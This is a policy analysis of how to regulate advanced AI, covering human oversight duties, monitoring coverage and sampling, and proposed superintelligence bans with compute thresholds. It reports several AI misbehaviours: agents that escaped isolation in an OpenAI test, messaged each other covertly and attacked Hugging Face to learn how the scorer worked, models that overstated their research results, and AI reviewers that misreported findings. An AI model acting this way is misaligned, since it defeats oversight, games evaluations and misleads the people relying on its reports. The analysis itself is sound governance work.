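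The monitoring depends less on alert staff because the run stops if they cannot clear a warning within the 30-minute window, much as the execution throttle in the EU's trading rules cuts off a trading system. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what it takes to run the models it watches.

A timed halt tests OpenAI's infrastructure, and the result depends little on how the model behaves. Evidence that monitors will notice a dangerous model comes from tests of the models themselves, and those tests are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if it can recognise that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute discusses this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that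 let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. A law that required only a fast halt would therefore secure the part of control that is easiest to prove, while the company might be getting worse at knowing when to halt a model.

### Is a weak duty better than none?

Supporters of oversight duties can reply that a duty is useful even if overseers miss many errors. It puts a named person or company in charge, so a borrower the software has wrongly refused has somebody to complain to. It also produces records. Without them, the experts Laux and Ruschemeier have in mind would have nothing to examine, and nobody could learn from a failure, as regulators did from Knight Capital's.

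The point about records is right. A single approval proves little, but 50,000 can show that one officer never overrides the software or that decisions get faster towards the end of a shift. A regulator could use those patterns to decide where to plant errors. Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight based on totals over days or weeks, in which someone looks for unfair patterns or declining accuracy and has the system retrained. This oversight depends on records and doesn't require anyone to catch an error in 72 seconds.

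However, a law can require records and name a responsible company without putting a person in front of every decision. Those benefits are therefore an argument for record-keeping and liability rules rather than for token approval. Having an approver may even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the lender can point to an officer who approved the refusal, it has less reason to fix the software or shorten the queue of 400 files.

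A weak duty can also take the place of a stronger rule, because a legislature that believes people are checking a system may see no need to restrict it. This was Green's main worry. Experiments since then have supported his doubts about overseers more than they have supported the policies he reviewed. The hotline study shows that he would be wrong to dismiss overseers altogether, but also that their effectiveness depends heavily on who they are and what they know.

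Green proposed putting the burden of proof on public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. This would turn a control duty into a conditional ban. Planted errors could supply part of the evidence for credit scoring or benefit claims, where an agency can collect hundreds of test cases in a few weeks. An agency that wanted an algorithm for rare emergencies would struggle to collect enough cases, so Green's rule would prevent it from using one.

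## Can a ban on a capability be defined and verified?

A regulator that cannot tell whether people control a system might prefer to ban the dangerous capability, because inspectors would then only have to establish what the system can do. Proposals to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, are the best test of this idea. Some define the ban by the capability itself, but it is hard to prove that a system has it. Others ban measurable steps towards it, such as very large training runs, which are easier to check but an imperfect guide to danger.

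### What the proposals would ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a draft bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes it and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

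On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, but their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. A system that meets either one counts as superintelligent.

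Five days later, Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill in the UK Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not back the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that bills of this kind very rarely become law. Sobel has also argued for an amendment with a different definition, which appears in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

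The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction.

| Text | A system is superintelligent if it |
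|---|---|
| US bill, human-performance definition | matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or is easy to modify so that it does |
| US bill, disempowerment definition | could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| UK bill | can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to defeat or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
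| UK amendment | can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" |
| MIRI's draft agreement | is so far above human performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |

Small changes in wording can change which systems a ban covers. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary says "match or exceed". The press release also adds systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Under the press release's wording, a system that only matches human intelligence would be legal unless it had one of those abilities.

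### Do the strongest models already match people?

The main evidence that the human-performance definition already covers the strongest models of December 2026 comes from mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, also with the help of AI.

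Hardly any human could have done one of these things. General-purpose models also write software and answer questions on almost any subject, so a prosecutor could argue that their range is broad. The prosecutor could also quote OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains.

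The defence would cite *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. It tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a research idea can only be checked by trying it. On this argument, a system that excels at proofs but fails at open-ended research does not match people across a broad range of tasks.

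The test is weaker evidence about December's models, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are no longer the strongest. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of what they could invent.

The dispute depends on which humans count, and the definition does not specify this. Epoch AI compared the models with the researchers who had invented the method. Most adults would have achieved 0% of the gain, and they cannot prove theorems either. Epoch AI's result is a serious objection if "human" means the best specialist in each field, but it is irrelevant if "human" means an average adult, because the strongest models are then almost certainly covered.

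Even then, "a broad range" doesn't have to include everything. If a model matched the best specialists in 140 of 200 kinds of mental work, a court could reasonably call that range broad, whatever the other 60 were. So the summary's wording probably already covers the strongest models.

The structure of the bill supports a narrower reading. Its pause on advanced AI development would have little effect if the ban already covered every advanced system, and courts usually prefer a reading that gives each part of a statute some effect. Sanders also described superintelligence on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which is a higher bar than matching one. A developer could not be sure which reading a court would choose, and the difference is large because the new agency would supervise the destruction of anything that counted as superintelligent.

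A legislature could remove much of the doubt by specifying the tasks, the people a system is compared with and the score. For example, it could ban any system that does at least 90 of 100 listed tasks as well as the median professional. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill sponsored by Josh Hawley, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, and that programme could run the necessary tests. But a developer could avoid the ban by training a model to do only 89 of the tasks well, and that model might be just as dangerous.

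### Could they disempower humanity?

The disempowerment definition is much harder to meet. The most worrying evidence so far comes from hacking. In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, coordinated in secret and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*).

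The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A government has network defenders, soldiers and paper records. Neither result comes close to showing that a model could overthrow a government, let alone disempower humanity.

However, the US definition also covers "undermining" the US government, and a model that could break into ministry networks might do that. The UK bill's definition is even closer to what current models can do, because it covers systems that "circumvent" the police or make the intelligence services ineffective, if doing so can cause serious damage to national security. The UK amendment is narrower. It joins its three conditions with "and", so a model that could compromise national security but not upend international stability would fall outside it.

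### Proof that comes too late

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (September 2025) explains the main difficulty with outcome-based definitions. If a law bans whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can show a breach until extinction has happened, when nobody is left to enforce the law.

Read literally, the US bill bans systems that have the capability to disempower humanity, whether or not they use it, so a developer would commit the offence as soon as the system existed. The offence would be hard to prove. An expert can testify that an unexploded bomb would have destroyed a building by calculating the force of the blast, but no comparable calculation exists for AI. An inspector can test a model's hacking and persuasiveness separately, but has no safe way to test whether it could combine them to overthrow a state, and only an actual overthrow would prove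 conclusively that it could.

Some people doubt that an exact definition is needed. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* raises the question of how much of a problem vagueness is, and courts do apply vague terms every day. The lawyer replies that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AI. Another reason to want an exact definition is that courts clarify vague terms over hundreds of cases, and a ban on superintelligence might produce only one case that matters.

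The lawyer's solution is to ban precursors, the measurable conditions that make the catastrophe possible, and to punish a breach without requiring proof of harm or intent. The lawyer models this on nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds for abilities such as self-copying without help, acquiring resources on a large scale, or systematic deception, but only as illustrations.

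The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8 kg figure to decide how much missing plutonium its inspectors must be able to detect. A country without nuclear weapons may hold far more under inspection, so the figure is not a ban. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. These thresholds mostly determine what inspectors watch, and they work because plutonium can be weighed, while nobody has an equivalent way to measure deception.

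### The precursors in the UK bill

Sobel believes that nobody would control a superintelligence once it existed, as he argued in PoliticsHome, so his bill also has to work earlier. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.
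- **Skills**, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Developers must take prescribed precautions against materially improving them.
- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research, which the bill bans outright.

Ministers could extend each list by regulation, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add to its schedules.

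Training a model to be materially better at one of the four skills counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, which is the main offence. A prosecutor would not have to show that the model could defeat the army. In the institute's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into the simulated network, while both Astra models did so every time. Almost any expert would call that a material improvement in hacking.

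The drawback is that the bill also covers security companies that train models to find flaws in their clients' networks. Under the bill, intending to produce benefits is no defence to intentional development. Ministers must keep the precautions proportionate to the risk, but this duty does not create an exception for defenders.

The bill gives inspectors strong powers to test capabilities. They can require access to a system, run their own tests without the company watching, and forbid the company to keep the test questions. This makes it harder to train a model to pass. Their powers of entry do not extend to private homes, and they can test a system only once it exists.

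The ban on automated research also depends on human control. It applies when an AI system materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having someone approve every stage. It would be as hard to establish whether that person understood what they were approving as it is for a loan officer with 400 files. The bill also refers to "meaningful human direction or control" for the four skills, but these are easier to check because an inspector can run the system with nobody helping it.

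### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues also define superintelligence by what it could do to humanity, but almost nothing in their draft agreement depends on proving that a system meets this definition. Any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits apply to training, the process that sets the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They measure the computation that goes into a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Post-training is further training of an existing model, and the draft treats all training of models made before the agreement as post-training.

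| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of older models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed only with advance reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Holding AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

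An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, whatever chips provide it. The draft also covers chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the limit would affect few hobbyists.

The training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times that much to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

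Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are banned unless they meet several conditions. The developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more lenient because a developer could start if the international agency had not replied within 30 days. The newer draft lets some work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

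The other main articles protect these limits, with Articles V and VI covering the chips. Within 120 days, every country must find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Article VII covers what the chips do. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. If they cannot tell whether a cluster is being used for something forbidden, its owner must switch it off. So the owner bears the risk that the inspectors' methods fail, much as the bank would under a conditional ban on payment agents.

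Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
- methods for training dangerous models outside monitored facilities, for instance by spreading the work over many places;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international body would decide which of this research to forbid and which only to monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better methods would let developers build more dangerous models within the same FLOP limit. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

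Article X allows inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. A serious weakness is that each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government cannot refuse an inspection. The earlier MIRI-linked treaty draft had a council of 15 that decided by majority. Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for the veto, and expect neither country to trust anyone else's findings anyway.

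### What inspectors could verify now

Scher and colleagues are most confident about finding large data centres. The table gives their view of how easily inspectors and intelligence agencies could find clusters of different sizes. The last two columns are calculated using 700 watts per H100, without cooling, and Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed (8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's maximum rate).

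| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 70 megawatts | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably within reach of intelligence agencies | 7 megawatts | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 700 kilowatts | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 70 kilowatts | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 11 kilowatts | 2 years |

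The 16-chip limit fits the training limit well. A group that stays under it needs two years to complete a forbidden training run and about a week to reach the level where monitoring begins. The mid-sized clusters in the table are the difficulty. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, might escape notice, and could complete a forbidden run in 12 days.

A developer could also spread the work across small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week without any loss of efficiency from splitting the work, or in ten weeks at a tenth of that efficiency. This would be a breach, because the draft treats chips that share a workload as one cluster, but there would be no large building for a satellite to photograph. The draft therefore restricts research on distributed training.

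For smaller clusters, inspectors would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and police work. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the sales records are already incomplete.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring production feasible because so few companies can make the parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them. China is building its own supply chain, which makes monitoring harder but not yet infeasible.

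Inspectors at a declared site could also distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. If the owner has to install slow cables, the chips can still answer users' questions but cannot train a large model together. A new training method could remove the need for fast connections.

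Scher and colleagues acknowledge that several parts of their draft are unfinished. They describe research on verifying AI as early-stage and their numbers as guesses that need further study. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip, and many of the monitoring methods, to unwritten annexes. Chips that could securely report their own use would need fewer inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

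They are also unsure how hard it would be to check what a finished model is doing. This mattered less in August 2025, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 came from running models, so inspectors now have more reason to worry about inference, but most of the draft's verification measures are for detecting training.

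Research is even harder to verify. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and think only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview that many people and track where they work, but they would be unlikely to notice three researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small projects may escape detection.

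Despite these gaps, Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, and they republished that judgement in the proceedings of a conference in July 2026. The judgement is plausible for huge training runs by companies that obey the law. Detecting a secret government project with a few thousand chips would depend on spies and informants, and nobody can say in advance how often they would succeed.

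### Two ways for a threshold to be wrong

Any ban that uses a measurable threshold as a proxy for danger will sometimes cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Suppose developers plan 100 training runs next year, and five would produce a dangerous model, but nobody knows which five. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP stops 60 runs, including all five dangerous ones. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP stops ten, including four of the dangerous ones. The lower limit prevents one more dangerous model but also blocks 49 more harmless ones (55 instead of 6). The lower limit is better if one dangerous model does more than 49 times as much harm as blocking one harmless model.

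Someone who thinks a dangerous model could end humanity will obviously want a low limit, which is why Scher and colleagues chose one. Someone who expects nothing worse than an expensive cyberattack might prefer the higher limit. The two could agree on every technical fact about FLOP and still disagree about where to set the limit.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Neither it nor DeepSeek-V3 has caused a catastrophe, yet the draft would forbid anyone to train a new model on the same scale unless they were granted an exception.

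A FLOP limit can miss dangerous systems. Better methods let developers build the same model with less computation, so a fixed limit weakens every year. The draft does not count the computation that a finished model uses, and a newly discovered way of prompting an old model may make it much more capable. Article XIII lets the international body test models and tighten the limits, but it can do so only after someone has noticed the change.

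The draft's largest omission is models that already exist. If governments adopted it in December 2026, companies could not train successors to GPT-6.2 Astra, but they could keep running it. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model is dangerous merely to run, controls on training are not enough and much more intrusive ones are needed. The human-performance definition in the US bill, by contrast, covers too much, because it might require companies to destroy models that millions of people use safely.

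Tests of a model's abilities seem a better guide to danger than the amount of computation (FLOP) used to train it, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. An inspector can count chips and hours in advance, but can test a model's hacking ability only after the model exists.

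A legislature could combine a FLOP threshold with testing by requiring tests, instead of imposing a ban, for models above the threshold. This would keep far fewer harmless systems off the market, since a model that passed could be sold. But testing before release is early enough only if a model can't do harm until it is released. The Hugging Face attack suggests that models can do harm earlier, because the agents carried it out during a safety exercise.

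## What happens to each rule when AI improves?

A rule about AI can stop working as AI improves, even while it remains in force. Under a control duty, the people in charge may see less of what a system does as AI becomes faster, more numerous or more expert than they are. A capability ban that relies on a fixed numerical threshold may end up allowing the systems its drafters feared, or forbidding ordinary ones. Legislators can update both kinds of rule, but most procedures for doing so are slow compared with the pace of AI.

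### More agents than anyone can watch

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and were looking for ways to cheat. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

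Suppose a law required a person to check every action such agents take. At one action a minute, 1,200 agents take 72,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so a full review needs 600 people at any moment, or about 2,500 on 40-hour weeks to cover nights and weekends. If the agents act every ten seconds, the review needs 3,600 people at a time. A company can double the number of agents by renting more computers, but hiring and training another 600 reviewers takes months.

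Thirty seconds is also an optimistic estimate, because METR's investigators found the agents' messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Extra time doesn't help reviewers who lack the expertise to follow what an agent is doing, and reviewers will lack it more often as agents do work that few people understand.

### Checking a sample

A company could instead check a random 1% of actions, which is 720 an hour and takes six reviewers. If a harmful scheme involves 300 actions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them reaches a reviewer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A single destructive action, such as deleting a customer's records, would go unreviewed 99 times out of 100.

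Sampling messages could have exposed the July attack, though people can only sample channels they know exist. METR estimates that at the attack's height, about 60% of the messages on the agents' main message board related to it, so if someone had picked five at random, there was only about a 1% chance that none of them would relate to the attack (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01).

Sampling the agents' own transcripts would avoid that problem but take far longer. If 1,200 of 30,000 agents were involved, a random sample of 75 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. Many of the transcripts METR examined were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading, so 75 transcripts of that length would take one person nearly two years of full-time reading.

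Reviewing a sample of an AI's actions cannsatisfy a duty to approve each one, such as the draft clause that requires a named person to see every transfer above £500. It could be enough under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which sets a duty to monitor the system and requires only appropriate and proportionate oversight.

### When an AI system does the reviewing

METR itself had too few people to read the transcripts. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These AI reviewers left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. One summarised an attacker's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its AI reviewers had lied.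 METR still thinks it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them.

A company could use AI in the same way to decide which actions people review. Suppose 72 of the 72,000 actions in an hour are harmful, and an AI monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would pass about 784 actions to people, so the company would need seven reviewers instead of 600. About seven harmful actions an hour would never reach a person. Reviewers may also miss some of the harmful actions that are flagged, because only one flagged action in twelve is harmful, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer, as the experiment with simulated luggage showed.

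A person could also check a sample of the actions the monitor cleared, but this would be slow. With seven harmful actions among 71,000 cleared, an extra reviewer would find one about every three and a half days.

Whether this arrangement counts as human control depends on how the law describes the duty:

- **Approval of each action.** AI review does not satisfy this, because no person sees most of the actions. Under the AI Act's rule on face matches, for example, two "natural persons" must confirm each match, so software cannot be one of the two.
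- **Supervision of a system.** AI review probably can satisfy this. Article 14 refers to "human-machine interface tools", and a monitor that picks out anomalies could be one, provided that people can still understand and override the system.
- **Control of limits.** AI review is hardly an issue here. Under the US market access rule, brokers already leave the checking of orders to software and have to control only the settings.

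Opponents of AI review could cite the *SCHUFA* judgment, under which a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. By analogy, if reviewers look only at what the monitor flags, the monitor decides that the other 71,000 actions may go ahead. The analogy is imperfect because *SCHUFA* concerned decisions about individuals under privacy law, but it suggests that a legislature should state whether AI may do the first review, and require companies that use it to measure how much it misses.

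### A limit that loosens by itself

Bans based on training computation, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, weaken because developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability.

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows what once took 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, this takes about 2.1 years. The estimate that it triples comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) explains. The study's data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

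Newer estimates differ widely. MIRI's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a factor of 16 to 60 per year, and its overall forecast, which also weighs earlier studies, is about 20. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, after counting all training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.

Experiments on small models suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that from 2019 to 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on scale and are much smaller for training runs that use little computation. According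 to Epoch AI, the paper's results imply a gain of 2.23 times a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 3.6 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 3.3 years to 15 months |
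| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1 year (3.3 years to 7 months) |
| MIRI | 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×) | 9 months (3.3 years to 5 months) |

The higher estimates are more relevant to a ban. They include progress by developers who are catching up, partly by training on the output of stronger models, which they could still do under a ban because the strong models already exist. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recent example. In September the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The run used about half as much computation as GPT-3 did in 2020, which would be roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well below the draft agreement's threshold for a ban, though the run would have needed approval.

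In November 2026 METR reported evidence that AI progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published on its own models. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then 7.1 times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

Over a limited range, loss falls by roughly equal steps each time effective computation (actual computation times efficiency) grows by the same factor. If loss falls 7.1 times as steeply, the old annual growth factor is therefore raised to the power of 7.1. It would be wrong to multiply by 7.1 and conclude that efficiency now improves by 21 times a year instead of three. If effective computation had been growing by 1.5 times a year, the new rate would be about 18 times. If it had been tripling, the new rate would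 be about 2,400 times, which is hard to believe. Both results also include any extra computation that OpenAI used. If the whole 18-fold gain came from efficiency, the limit would weaken tenfold in about ten months.

The new pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had neglected larger pretraining runs for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that a METR note of 5 December addresses why two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. The November analysis is a good reason to distrust the old figure of three, but it does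 not provide a new figure.

Regulators could keep the ban equally strict by lowering the limit as efficiency improves. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years. A group of 16 H100 chips, which the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, can reach the lower limit in about a week. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

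A fixed limit can also become too broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If the computation used to train ordinary products grew at the same pace, the successor to a product trained with 10²³ FLOP today would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a year and a half, whether or not it was dangerous.

### Measuring something other than computation

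California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks that the threshold alone can miss powerful models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead since June.

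backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A reply to the post points out that the biggest Claude models may still exceed 10²⁶. That is a fair correction, but a ban has to stop every dangerous model, including the efficient ones.

A limit based on pretraining loss would adjust for efficiency automatically, because a better training method lowers the loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. As Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models, which makes the plan a voluntary conditional ban.

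Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, around 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

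Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that a loss limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies measure loss on different data and split text into tokens differently, so an inspector could not compare their losses directly. Kaplan would combine a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. This is a better basis for a rule, but the tests would need constant revision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

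### Once anyone can download the capability

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. A legislature that starts drafting a ban when a leading company first shows a capability therefore has a few months before people can download a model that has it. After that, it is too late to ban developing the capability, and enforcing a ban on possessing it means searching for copies of the model's files.

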